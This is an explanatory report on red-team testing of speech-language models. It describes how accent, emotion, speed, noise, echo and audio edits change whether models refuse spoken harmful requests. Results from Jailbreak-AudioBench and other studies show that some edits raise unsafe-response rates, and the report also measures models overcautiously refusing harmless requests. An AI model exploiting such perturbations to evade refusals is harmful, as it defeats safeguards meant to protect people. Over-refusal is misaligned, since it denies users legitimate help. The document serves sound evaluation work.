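# Accent, Emotion, Speaking Rate, Noise, Reverberation and Codec Compression in Safety Tests of Speech-Language Models

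## How speech-language models take in sound, and what counts as a safety failure

A speech-language model is a language model that takes spoken input, directly or through a transcript, and answers it. Papers also call these models audio LLMs or large audio-language models, and voice assistants and automated telephone agents run on them. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions on making an illegal drug. Many tests of that training use clean speech in a neutral voice, but ordinary users have accents, get upset, talk fast, and speak from kitchens and trains over connections that compress the sound. In a growing number of tests, researchers therefore keep the words of a harmful request fixed, change the speaker's voice, surroundings or connection, and check whether the model still refuses.

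The concern that poor audio could make speech-language models less safe began with OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024), the safety document for a model that handles text, images and sound in one neural network. The card briefly mentions "anecdotal evidence of decreases in safety robustness" from low-quality input audio, background noise and echoes. OpenAI saw similar decreases when someone interrupted the model while it was speaking. The evidence came from internal testing and from more than 100 outside red teamers, people who probe a system for failures. OpenAI did not report how many cases it found or how large the effect was.

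The same document does contain results for clean speech. OpenAI converted its existing text safety tests to audio with a speech synthesiser. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on text and 0.93 on audio for avoiding unsafe output, and 0.81 and 0.82 for not refusing harmless requests. Its refusal behaviour therefore carried over almost entirely to synthetic speech, and OpenAI also found no variation in safety behaviour across speakers' voices. But OpenAI warned that tests of this kind may not capture intonation, background noise or cross-talk, so there was still no published measurement to test the concern about poor sound.

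### From waveform to answer

A spoken request about seven seconds long is a realistic example. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a synthesiser to read out 520 harmful requests in several emotions. The requests averaged 12 words, and the recordings averaged 7.3 seconds.

A microphone turns air pressure into an electrical signal, and the device stores the signal's value many thousands of times a second. The model's software then converts every recording to one sampling rate. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives a rate of 16,000 samples a second for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni, so the seven-second request becomes 112,000 numbers. A sampling rate can represent only frequencies up to half its value, so this step removes anything above 8,000 hertz.

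The next step produces a spectrogram, which shows how the energy at each frequency changes over time. The software takes a 25-millisecond window of sound, measures the energy in 128 frequency bands, then moves the window forward 10 milliseconds and measures again. The bands follow the mel scale, so they are narrower at low frequencies than at high ones, which roughly matches human hearing. Seven seconds of sound produce about 700 columns of 128 numbers. Pitch, pace, hiss and room echo all affect these numbers.

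An audio encoder, itself a neural network, converts the spectrogram into a shorter sequence of vectors (lists of numbers). The encoder of Qwen3.5-Omni produces one vector for every 160 milliseconds of audio, or about 44 for the whole request. The information these vectors keep depends on what the encoder was trained to do. The Qwen Team trained this one on 40 million hours of audio, paired with text from a speech recogniser. For the previous model, *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) gives a training mixture of 90% speech recognition and 10% audio understanding. Such training favours vectors that make the words easy to recover and puts much less weight on how the speaker sounded.

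A text model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector from a fixed table. The encoder's vectors differ from these, so a projector converts them into similar ones. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) names two popular projector designs. One is a small feed-forward network that resizes the encoder's vectors to match the text ones. The other, the Q-Former, uses a set of trained query vectors, each gathering information from across the speech, so that the output has a fixed length.

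The language model then reads the converted speech vectors together with any text, such as the developer's standing instructions, and writes its answer one token at a time. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, a survey of the field, put the whole chain in one line:

next token = Seq( Adp( Enc( X ) ), text )

Here X is the waveform, Enc is the encoder, Adp is the projector (which the survey calls an adapter), and Seq is the language model. The frontend is everything that happens to the sound before it reaches Seq.

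Different models share much of the early part of this chain. *OmniVinci* (2025) describes a model from another developer that uses the same 16,000 samples per second, 128 frequency bands, 25-millisecond window and 10-millisecond step, as does OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3. Any detail these settings discard is missing from every model that uses them, so when several of these models fail on the same kind of sound, their failures may not be independent.

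### Three ways to connect sound to a language model

The oldest arrangement is the cascade, in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and passes only the words to an ordinary text model. Accent, anger, pace and echo can affect the text model only by causing mistakes in the transcript. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, call cascades inherently lossy for this reason. The loss matters for sarcasm, an example that Arora and colleagues use, because intonation can reverse a sentence's meaning and the transcript will not show it. But the loss is an advantage for safety, because if the transcript is right, the text model receives the same input as if the user had typed it, and all of its safety training applies.

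Qwen3.5-Omni belongs to a second group, in which the language model receives continuous vectors from the frontend. These vectors can carry whatever the encoder and projector preserve, including accent, emotion, pitch, speaking rate, the hum of a fan and cues to the size of a room. Aloufi and colleagues argue that continuous vectors keep richer information about the voice and therefore give the sound more ways to affect the meaning that the model extracts. But information can reach the model without having much effect. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found that pitch and loudness could still be read from inside two models that made little use of them.

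A third group of models takes discrete tokens as input. A tokeniser cuts the sound into short slices and replaces each with an entry from a learned codebook. Apertus 1.5 is an open model from Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre. Its tokeniser takes in 24,000 samples a second and emits one of 4,096 codes for every 600 samples (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). That makes 40 tokens a second, or 280 for the seven-second request. The codes are added to the model's vocabulary, and no audio encoder runs inside the language model. A slight change in the sound may leave a token as it was, or it may push the slice over a boundary between codes and produce a different token.

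How much of a speaker's voice survives in tokens depends on the type of token. Phonetic tokens come mostly from networks that learned the structure of speech, and they track speech sounds while dropping much of what identifies the speaker. Codec tokens come from audio compression, which aims to rebuild the original recording, so they keep far more acoustic detail. Some systems merge runs of identical tokens to save space, and Arora and colleagues point out that this erases how long each sound lasted, which is part of what makes speech fast or slow. The Apertus developers scale every clip to the same peak level before tokenising it, so a quiet recording and a loud one of the same sentence reach the model at equal volume, although a shout still has a different sound quality from a murmur.

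These groups overlap. *LongCat-Flash-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that took discrete tokens as input in the first four stages of pre-training and continuous features from the fifth. Its tokeniser has one codebook for content and three for acoustic detail. Xu and colleagues mention another variant, Gemma 4 12B, which has no separate encoder and projects raw audio straight into the language model's input space. Finished products can also include separate filters. OpenAI ran a moderation model on transcripts of users' speech to GPT-4o and of its replies, and blocked the reply if either transcript looked harmful. Tests run through such an app measure the speech-language model and the transcript-based filter together.

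### Where refusal comes from

Most of these systems learned to refuse from text, because developers usually attach a frontend to a language model that already refuses harmful typed requests. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) describes a recipe that trains only the projector and leaves the language model, including its learned refusals, unchanged. Other developers also train on spoken conversations. For Apertus 1.5, they used a synthesiser to voice the user's side of roughly 640,000 chat conversations so that the assistant's habits would carry over to spoken instructions. However, the last alignment stage of the smaller Apertus model, which trains it on the project's published charter of values, uses only text.

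In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) describe refusal of spoken requests as inherited from text and not reinforced with audio safety data. They describe this refusal as fragile when the frontend's output does not resemble text.

We can picture each request inside the language model as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Safety training on typed examples teaches the model to refuse requests that fall in a certain region of that space. A harmful request spoken in a clear voice should fall close to its typed version, inside that region. With a heavy echo, the same request might fall outside the region but still close enough to the typed version for the model to understand it.

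This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it is indirect. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, traced the leaning towards refusal at the first word mainly to the middle and later layers of the inherited text model. *SARSteer* (2025) reports that a model arranges harmful and harmless requests differently for audio than for text. But plain speech often causes little trouble. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a broad test of current models, found that moving from text to audio does no substantial damage to safety, although text safeguards carry over only partly when privacy is included. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of the time on clean audio, more often than on text. For the stronger models, then, speaking a request is probably not enough to push it out of the region, and any large effect would have to come from changes to the speech itself.

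### Voice and channel

The sound of a spoken request can change in two ways while the words stay the same. A paralinguistic factor is a property of how someone says something, such as the speaking rate when a commuter who is late for a train asks the phone for the platform number at nearly twice the normal pace. A channel factor is something that happens to the sound between the mouth and the model, such as the echo when the same commuter asks calmly over a speakerphone in a tiled bathroom. A perturbation is a controlled change that a tester makes to one of these factors while keeping the words the same.

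The frontend has no separate inputs for differences in how people speak and for distortions added by the room or the recording. Both change the same spectrogram. Fast speech packs more syllables into each 160-millisecond vector, and echo spreads the energy of one syllable into the next. The two kinds of change also occur together, since people raise their voices in noisy rooms. It is therefore an open question whether a model that fails under both an accent and background noise has one weakness or two.

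### Counting failures

The main measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack or jailbreak success rate. A judge model, usually another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or not. A second measure, the benign refusal rate, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. It is needed because a model that refused every request would have an unsafe-response rate of zero but be useless.

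In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) measured baseline rates for two safety failures, unsafe responses and refusals of harmless requests. They played 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in plain synthetic speech to ten open models. The average unsafe-response rate was 0.071 and the average benign refusal rate was 0.171. The models therefore refused about one harmless request in six even when the audio was unaltered, and a study that reports only unsafe responses would miss this more frequent failure.

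Some studies use a cheaper measure, the non-refusal rate. It is the share of harmful requests whose answer contains no refusal phrase, such as "I cannot". A simple text search can compute it, but it treats a harmful answer and a meaningless one alike. Suppose a tester plays 100 harmful requests to a model, first clean and then with a loud fan running (the numbers are invented):

| Answer to a harmful request | Clean | With fan |
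|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrase, nothing harmful | 84 | 60 |
| Refusal phrase, then harmful content anyway | 2 | 1 |
| No refusal phrase, harmful content | 6 | 5 |
| No refusal phrase, off-topic or garbled | 8 | 34 |
| **Non-refusal rate** | **14%** | **39%** |
| **Unsafe-response rate** | **8%** | **6%** |

The fan nearly triples the failures on one measure but makes the model slightly safer on the other. If the tester also plays 50 harmless requests, and the model refuses 4 when the audio is clean and 9 with the fan noise, the benign refusal rate rises from 8% to 18%.

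In real test results, the non-refusal rate and the unsafe-response rate can differ widely, and neither sets a limit on the other. In the 2025 emotion tests by Feng and colleagues, the open model SALMONN 7B had a non-refusal rate of about 20% on typed requests and 87% on spoken ones, but its unsafe-response rate rose only from 24% to 28%. On typed requests, the larger SALMONN 13B had a non-refusal rate of 30% and an unsafe-response rate of 48%, so at least 18 in every 100 answers contained a refusal phrase and still counted as harmful.

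Word error rate measures how accurately speech was transcribed. It is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says "please turn off the kitchen lights before nine" and a recogniser returns "please turn off chicken lights before nine thirty", the recogniser has deleted "the", substituted "chicken" for "kitchen" and inserted "thirty". Three errors in eight spoken words give a word error rate of 37.5%. The measure weights every word equally, so losing "the" counts as much as losing the one word that made a request dangerous.

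### Four routes from a changed sound to a changed answer

A perturbation can change the outcome by making the system misrecognize words. In a harmless example from Billa, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the only clue that the question was about Canada. A speech-language model and a cascade built on the same text model both gave the same wrong city. With a harmful request, such an error could prevent a safety failure or cause one. If the dangerous word is lost, the model may answer an innocent question instead. But if the rest of the sentence still conveys the harmful purpose, the model may comply because the word most likely to trigger a refusal is missing. A harmless request can also be misrecognized as harmful and refused.

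A second possibility is that the model recognises the words but still does not refuse. The spatial picture describes this case, which would show up as a low word error rate together with a raised unsafe-response rate. However, testers often take the transcript from a separate recogniser, which shows that the words were recoverable but not that the speech-language model recovered them. Aloufi and colleagues measure the model's own comprehension as well as its safety for this sort of reason. In a cascade with a correct transcript, the voice cannot affect refusal in this way, because the text model receives the same input whatever the voice sounded like.

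Tone of voice can also change what the model infers about the speaker's intention. A question about how many sleeping tablets are dangerous may call for different answers when the speaker sounds like a parent checking a label and when the speaker is in tears. Sarcasm, fear and playfulness can also change the most sensible reading of a sentence. A cascade loses nearly all of this information. In the other designs, a model may answer differently because of tone, and this may be an error or the right response. A difference between the answers to two voices can therefore be called a safety failure only after someone decides what the answer should have been. A judge model given only the written request and answer lacks the information to decide this.

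Lastly, the answer may become too confused to be harmful. Heavy noise can obscure so much of the request that the model answers the wrong question or produces nonsense. The non-refusal rate then rises while the unsafe-response rate falls, as with the fan. A weak model may likewise look safe because it seldom gives a useful answer to any request.

Several of these routes can operate in one test, and their effects can cancel out. If an echo causes a model to give harmful answers to ten requests it used to refuse, and garbles ten other answers so that they are no longer harmful, the unsafe-response rate stays the same even though the model behaves differently on twenty requests.

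## How to test one factor at a time

Playing each request twice, once clean and once with a single change to the sound, and comparing the two answers reveals more than comparing the total numbers of unsafe answers. In the totals, answers that become unsafe are offset by answers that become safe. If nothing else differs between the two recordings, the change in sound explains the change in the answer. This condition is hard to meet with speech, because most ways of altering one property of a voice also alter others.

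### A test from start to finish

To test whether room echo makes a model less likely to refuse, a tester needs a fixed list of harmful requests and another of harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests should touch on sensitive subjects, because an overcautious model is most likely to refuse those by mistake. One example is a request for a short story whose main character uses heroin.

A synthesiser then reads every request in one voice. Aloufi and colleagues used a neutral female voice with an American accent for all 1,400 of their harmful requests, so differences between topics could not come from the speaker. A result for one voice may not hold for another, so a careful tester repeats the whole test with a second voice.

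Next, the tester adds echo at several strengths, because a single strength cannot show whether the effect grows, levels off or reverses. In the 2025 emotion tests by Feng and colleagues, for example, five of the ten models gave the most unsafe answers at medium intensity. The tester should also run the clean clips through the same software with the echo set to zero, so that both versions have any side effects of resampling or saving the file.

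The tester also types the same requests into the model. If clean speech produces more unsafe answers than text does, part of the problem comes from speech in general, not from the echo. The tester transcribes every clip with a speech recogniser to check that the words are still intelligible.

Many systems choose each token partly at random, so the answer to the same clip can change from one run to the next. *VoxSafeBench* avoided this with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. A tester who cannot switch the randomness off can play the clean clips twice and count how many answers change. To show an effect, echo has to change clearly more answers than the repeat did. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference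 is zero.

Finally, a judge model labels each answer without being told which version of the clip produced it, and the tester lines up the pairs.

### The arithmetic of a paired comparison

Suppose the tester plays 520 harmful requests. The model gives 16 unsafe answers when the speech is clean and 28 when it has an echo (the numbers are invented). Lining up the pairs gives this table:

| | Unsafe with echo | Safe with echo | Total |
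|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe when clean** | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| **Safe when clean** | 20 | 484 | 504 |
| **Total** | 28 | 492 | 520 |

The echo made 20 answers unsafe and 8 answers safe. The other 492 requests got the same label both times, so they carry no information about a difference between the two conditions. If the echo had no real effect, each of the 28 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like 28 coin tosses, and we would expect about 14 in each direction. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from that even split:

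χ² = (20 − 8)² / (20 + 8) = 144 / 28 ≈ 5.1

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 5.1 or more about 2% of the time. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious version that subtracts one from the difference before squaring it, which gives 4.3 here. With so few changes, a tester can also calculate the exact coin-toss probability, which is 3.6% here. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this method to compare two models' Yiddish. All three versions give moderate evidence of a real effect.

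The totals of 16 and 28 are much less informative, because many different tables produce them. If 12 answers had become unsafe and none had become safe, the statistic would be 12. If all 16 of the original unsafe answers had become safe and 28 others had become unsafe, it would be 3.3, which is below the threshold. A tester who treated the two conditions as unpaired groups of 520 requests each would get 3.4 and conclude that the echo might have had no effect.

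Pairing helps because some requests are likely to get an unsafe answer however they sound, and others almost never do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a 2024 paper on the statistics of model testing, shows that pairing scores by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing two separate averages, whenever the two sets of scores tend to be high or low on the same questions.

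A single rate also needs a margin of error. For a rate of 3% on 520 requests, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

3% ± 1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 520) = 3% ± 1.5 points.

The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for rates near zero, runs from 1.9% to 4.9% for the 16 unsafe answers and from 3.8% to 7.7% for the 28. These intervals overlap, but the paired test shows a difference, estimated at 2.3 percentage points with a paired interval of about 0.3 to 4.3.

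The effect of a single factor is hardest to detect in the safest models because they rarely fail. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied 20 edits to spoken harmful requests. GPT-4o-Audio gave an unsafe answer to 2 of 262 unedited requests, and the largest increase from any edit on that set was 1.5 percentage points, or four more unsafe answers. Even if no answer changed from unsafe to safe, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. These results are consistent with a robust model, but the test could not have detected a small weakness.

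Testing many factors creates the opposite risk, a false alarm. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out that if a tester runs six independent comparisons at the 5% level and no factor has any effect, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The main results of Cheng and colleagues cover 20 edits, nine models and two sets of requests, or 360 comparisons. About 18 of these would be significant at the 5% level even if no edit had any effect. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, the limit becomes 0.8%, and the echo result above is no longer significant.

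Different versions of the same request are not independent tests. Applying three strengths of echo to 520 requests gives 1,560 clips, but a request that fails at one strength is likely to fail at the next. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which tests several paraphrases of each question, calculates its uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

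### When more than one thing changes

A statistical comparison can show that two sets of clips produced different answers, but it cannot show that echo, anger or an accent was the only difference between the clips.

Synthesisers often make it hard to change only one factor. When a tester requests an angry or foreign-sounding voice, the synthesiser may also change the speed, the clarity and the pronunciation of individual words. Feng and colleagues kept the speaker and the words the same across emotions, but their disgusted clips averaged 8.4 seconds and their fearful ones 7.0. A difference between the model's answers to those two emotions could therefore be partly due to speaking rate.

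The problem is larger in *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, where the unedited clips come from Google's text-to-speech service, the emotional clips from a different synthesiser and the accented clips from voice-conversion software. An unedited clip and a laughing one therefore differ in synthesiser and voice as well as emotion. Feng and colleagues avoid this in their emotion tests by using one synthesiser for both the neutral and the emotional clips. For accents, a tester could run the neutral clips through the same conversion software with a neutral target voice.

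Voice cloning can also introduce a channel factor by accident. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings to find out why speech recognisers handle real and synthetic speech differently. A cloned voice inherited part of the sound of its source recording, including the channel. If a tester clones an accent from a clip made on a cheap microphone, the clone may also carry some of that microphone's sound. The experiment also shows that it is hard to change speed alone. When the researchers used the synthesiser's speed control to match the pace of the real speakers, the error rate on synthetic speech went from 5.2 points above the rate on real recordings to 13.5 points above it. They could not tell whether the timing itself was harder to recognise or the speed control had damaged the speech.

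Editing a finished recording keeps the voice and the synthesiser fixed, but leaves artefacts. Software that stretches speech or shifts its pitch can smear consonants or add a metallic sound. One of the edits in *Jailbreak-AudioBench* multiplies the volume of a short segment, usually the first second, by up to ten. If the result exceeds the range the file can store, the peaks are cut off, so the segment is distorted as well as louder. Testers can check for the effect of artefacts by applying an edit and then reversing it, for example by slowing a clip down and speeding it up again. The words, pitch and pace then match the original, but most of the artefacts remain. If the model's answers still change, the artefacts are probably responsible.

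Listening checks catch some of these faults. Feng and colleagues had at least three people check every emotional clip, and remade any clip unless all the checkers agreed on its emotion and intensity. For *VoxSafeBench*, two listeners identified each accent more than 90% of the time. Neither was a native speaker of every variety, so *VoxSafeBench* claims only that the accents were distinguishable, not that they were authentic. These checks confirm that the intended change is audible, but listeners can easily miss an unintended change when they have been asked about something else.

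### Errors in the scoring

Judges apply different thresholds for counting an answer as unsafe. Aloufi and colleagues count an answer as unsafe if it even partly serves the harmful purpose, with or without a warning. Feng and colleagues' 2026 comparison of audio jailbreaks requires specific, usable content and treats vague information as safe. Cheng and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, and also require the answer to be longer than 50 words. Unsafe-response rates are therefore not comparable across studies, although a difference between two conditions within one study may be.

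The length rule can distort even that. It is meant to exclude brief acknowledgements, but a short answer can be harmful, and a change in the sound can make answers shorter. Aloufi and colleagues found that adversarially altered audio considerably shortened Qwen2-Audio's answers but largely preserved their meaning. If echo also shortened answers, harmful ones would drop below the 50-word minimum and the model would appear safer.

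Counting refusal phrases without reading the answer can reverse a result, as with the fan noise in the earlier example. In the 2025 emotion tests, changing from a neutral to an angry voice raised SALMONN 7B's non-refusal rate from 83% to 91% but lowered its unsafe-response rate from 34% to 22%.

Several teams have compared their judge models with people:

| Study | Answers checked | People | Result |
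|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues, 2026, unsafe answers | 20 per pairing of attack and defence | 4 graduate students | Cohen's kappa 0.858 |
| The same study, refusals of harmless requests | 100 per defence | 4 graduate students | Cohen's kappa 0.813 |
| *VoxSafeBench* | 480 | 3 researchers, alongside 3 judge models | Fleiss' kappa 0.78 |
| Aloufi and colleagues, safety label | 50 | 1 co-author | Same label for 68% |
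| Cheng and colleagues | 262 per model | 3 volunteers | People's rates 0.4 to 4.5 points higher |

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because unsafe answers are rare. Two people who each label a random 95% of answers safe will still agree on about 90% of them. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

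Aloufi and colleagues report an overall agreement of 85%, but agreement on the safety label was 68%. The overall average includes easier tasks, such as deciding whether the model had understood the question, where agreement was 96%. The judge had four safety labels to choose from, so some disagreements may be between neighbouring labels, such as a refusal and a harmless answer, and would not affect the unsafe-response rate. The 68% figure is based on only 50 answers, so its margin of error is about 13 points either way.

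The gaps Cheng and colleagues found between Llama Guard 3 and the human volunteers are small in percentage points but large relative to the few unsafe answers the safer models gave. Llama Guard 3 labeled 9 of 262 answers from VITA-1.5 unsafe, while the three volunteers labeled 19, 17 and 14 unsafe. The volunteers read only the answers to unedited clips, so the comparison does not show whether Llama Guard 3 makes the same errors when the audio has been edited.

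This is a serious gap, because a judge can be reliable on one kind of answer and unreliable on another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels of answers to typed harmful requests, many of them disguised or altered to get past a model's safeguards. The judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the type of attack, the model or the topic changed. The human labels cover only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easily classified plain refusals, so accuracy over all answers would be higher. Still, a noisy or echoing clip may well produce the rambling, half-relevant answers that judges find difficult.

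Judging errors mostly add noise to a paired test if they are equally common in both conditions, but they can produce a false effect if the judge's error rate depends on the sound. In the echo example, about 500 of the 520 answers are safe. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers when the speech was clean and 3% when it had an echo, the echo condition would get about ten extra unsafe labels, nearly the whole difference of twelve. Such false alarms also accumulate when a tester tries many versions of a request and counts it as a failure if any version gets an answer labeled unsafe. To guard against these errors, people should check a sample of answers from each condition separately.

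### Discarding speech that is hard to understand

Many testers use an intelligibility gate to separate misheard words from failures of safety training. They transcribe every clip with a speech recogniser and discard or remake any clip whose word error rate is above a set limit. If the unsafe-response rate still rises among the remaining clips, misheard words are a less likely explanation.

Limits on word error rate differ widely. *VoxSafeBench* discarded clips above 5%. Feng and colleagues (2026) set limits between 15% and 30% depending on the language, with 25% for English. One wrong word in a twelve-word request is an error rate of 8.3%, so a 5% limit accepts only a perfect transcript, while a 25% limit accepts up to three wrong words.

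The result also depends on the recogniser. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Whisper-Base, a small recogniser, had up to nearly three times as many errors as Whisper-Large on the same kinds of unsafe speech. Both made noticeably more errors on speech about self-harm than on most other topics, so a gate could remove more of those requests and change the mix of topics in the test. A gate can also remove more clips in some accents than in others. The *VoxSafeBench* gate discarded 9.2% of clips in African English and 6.8% in Indian English, but between 1.4% and 5.3% for the Chinese varieties, so the results omit more of the hardest clips from the accents that machines understand worst.

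Remaking a clip keeps the request in the test but replaces a difficult recording with an easier one. Feng and colleagues remade the original recording if any of its edited versions failed the gate. This keeps the requests matched, but it selects recordings that still pass the gate after editing, so the edits probably seem to have less effect than they would on ordinary speech.

Some testers measure understanding in other ways. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) had listeners rate 150 clips with increasing noise on a scale from 0 to 10, then used the ratings to set the cutoff for an automatic score of similarity in meaning. Aloufi and colleagues tested the model's own comprehension and scored its safety only on requests it had understood. But their judge had to infer understanding from the answer, and its instructions allowed a refusal to count as understanding. A refusal such as "I can't help with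 that" fits almost any request, so it doesn't show that the model heard the request correctly.

Every gate also excludes errors that happen in real use, because a phone assistant in a tiled bathroom has to answer even when it mishears. It is therefore worth reporting results without the gate, which are closer to what users experience, alongside results with it, which give better evidence about the cause. In the echo example, suppose that 60 clips fail the gate, including 9 of the 20 requests that became unsafe and 2 of the 8 that became safe. The tester removes those 60 requests from both the clean and the echo results, which leaves 11 requests that became unsafe and 6 that became safe. The statistic falls from 5.1 to 1.5. Users would still face the full effect, but much of it would come from clips in which the recogniser also lost words. The 17 remaining changes are too few to rule out a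 smaller effect on requests that remained clear.

### Synthetic speech, human recordings and real rooms

Nearly all of these tests use synthetic speech. *VoxSafeBench* argues that this is the only practical way to change one property of a speaker while keeping everything else the same. A person asked to sound angry will also speak faster or louder, and will not say the sentence quite the same way twice. Human recordings are more realistic, but they make it harder to isolate one factor.

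Where researchers have compared synthetic and human speech, the results have been fairly close. Three adults recorded the scripts for several *VoxSafeBench* tests, and average scores were within 3.2 points of those for the synthetic versions. Those tests used harmless words and measured whether models responded to cues such as an angry voice or a child in the background, so they do not directly support results about refusing harmful requests. The recordings also did not cover accents. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which tests whether models give in to a user's wrong opinion, compares a synthetic voice with three human speakers on 100 mathematics questions. Accuracy differed by no more than two points, but one measure of giving in differed by six points for Qwen2-Audio.

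*Synthetic Twins* found that the error rate for one synthesiser's standard voices was 5.7 points lower than for the real recordings. Adding the background noise, frequency balance and compression of the real recordings reduced the gap to 1.8 points. But the correlation between sentence difficulty in synthetic and real speech was only 0.38 for the standard voices and 0.35 after these additions, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. The best of three synthesisers reached 0.62 with clones of the actual speakers' voices. A synthetic test could therefore give roughly the right overall error rate even if the requests that fail are different from those that would fail with real speakers.

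A third option for echo and noise is to play a fixed clip through a loudspeaker and record it again across a room. This keeps the voice and words the same while passing the sound through real air, a real microphone and any processing the device applies. A computer can imitate the room by convolving the clip with an impulse response, a recording of how the room responds to one short click. This is cheap and exactly repeatable, but it leaves out distortion from the loudspeaker, people moving about, and the automatic volume control and echo cancellation found in many phones. Feng and colleagues list microphone recordings and physical playback among the conditions their 2026 comparison may not capture, and Cheng and colleagues also began with synthetic speech and edited it with software. Both groups' results for noise and other channel factors therefore come from files altered on a computer,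 and the effect of a real room could be larger or smaller.

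## The factors compared on the same models

Most tests of altered speech cover one factor and use their own requests, judge and models, so a larger effect in one study than in another may not be due to the factor. Four groups of researchers reduced this problem by each applying many kinds of change to one set of requests and playing the results to one set of models. Even these studies cannot rank the factors by strength, because a pitch shift of four semitones and a given level of crowd noise cannot be measured in a common unit. But they can show whether a model that fails under one change also fails under others, and whether different models fail under the same changes.

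### Twenty edits on nine models

Cheng and colleagues took 4,700 harmful questions from four text benchmarks for *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, although the counts they list add up to 4,430. GPT-4o and human reviewers sorted the questions by level of threat into 2,497 explicit and 2,203 implicit ones. Software then made 20 edited versions of each question's audio clip. Four shift the pitch, three make the intonation rise in steps, two change the speed, three make a segment louder, three add background noise, and two add laughter or screaming. The other three convert the voice to a celebrity's, which the researchers call an accent although it changes the whole voice. Each model received each clip once, and Llama Guard 3 judged the answers with the 50-word minimum described earlier.

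These are the results for the explicit questions, with changes in percentage points:

| Model | Unsafe when unedited | Edits that raised the rate | Edits that lowered it | Average change | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | 8 | 12 | −2.5 | −13.6 to +4.0 |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 1 | 19 | −4.8 | −13.6 to +0.2 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 1 | 19 | −4.1 | −7.7 to +1.1 |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 16 | 4 | +4.8 | −27.6 to +21.4 |
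| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | 18 | 2 | +14.9 | −22.9 to +28.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | 15 | 4 | +1.7 | −0.5 to +5.6 |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | 16 | 4 | +1.2 | −2.2 to +5.5 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | 11 | 9 | +0.4 | −8.1 to +7.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 14 | 2 | +0.5 | −0.4 to +1.5 |

Of the 20 edits, 18 raised SALMONN-13B's rate and nearly all lowered Qwen2-Audio's, although both models received the same recordings. On the implicit questions, where rates were lower, the same 18 edits raised SALMONN-13B's rate and 16 lowered Qwen2-Audio's.

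Cheng and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio, SpeechGPT and BLSP as resilient. That may be too generous, because an edit can also lower the unsafe-response rate by making the question hard to understand. Under one edit, SpeechGPT's rate fell from 14.1% to 0.5%, and the model failing to understand the questions explains that drop at least as well as better refusal. The study reports no measure of comprehension and used no harmless requests, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

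GPT-4o-Audio was tested on only 262 explicit and 237 implicit questions because the full set would have cost too much. Its rate never moved by more than 1.7 points. The rate rose 14 times and fell twice, but this is weak evidence that the edits made the model less safe, because a rate so close to zero has almost no room to fall.

### Whether the model matters more than the factor

The explicit questions give 180 changes, one for each combination of nine models and 20 edits. An analysis of variance treats each change as a sum:

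change = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the edit + remainder

A model's effect is the difference between its average change and the overall average, and an edit's effect is defined the same way. The remainder is the part of a change specific to that edit on that model. When this calculation is applied to the published rates, the model accounts for about 40% of the variation, the edit for 9% and the remainder for 51%. The result does not depend on the two SALMONN models, which have by far the largest changes. Without them, the shares are 40%, 3% and 56%.

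The model therefore matters more than the factor, but together they leave half the variation unexplained. Chance accounts for little of that half, because with 2,497 questions it typically moves the difference between two rates by about one point, while the unexplained part is typically six points, or three without the SALMONN models. Even the two SALMONN models, which share a design but differ in size, moved in opposite directions under four of the 20 edits. Faster speech raised the smaller model's rate by 14.3 points and lowered the larger one's by 22.9.

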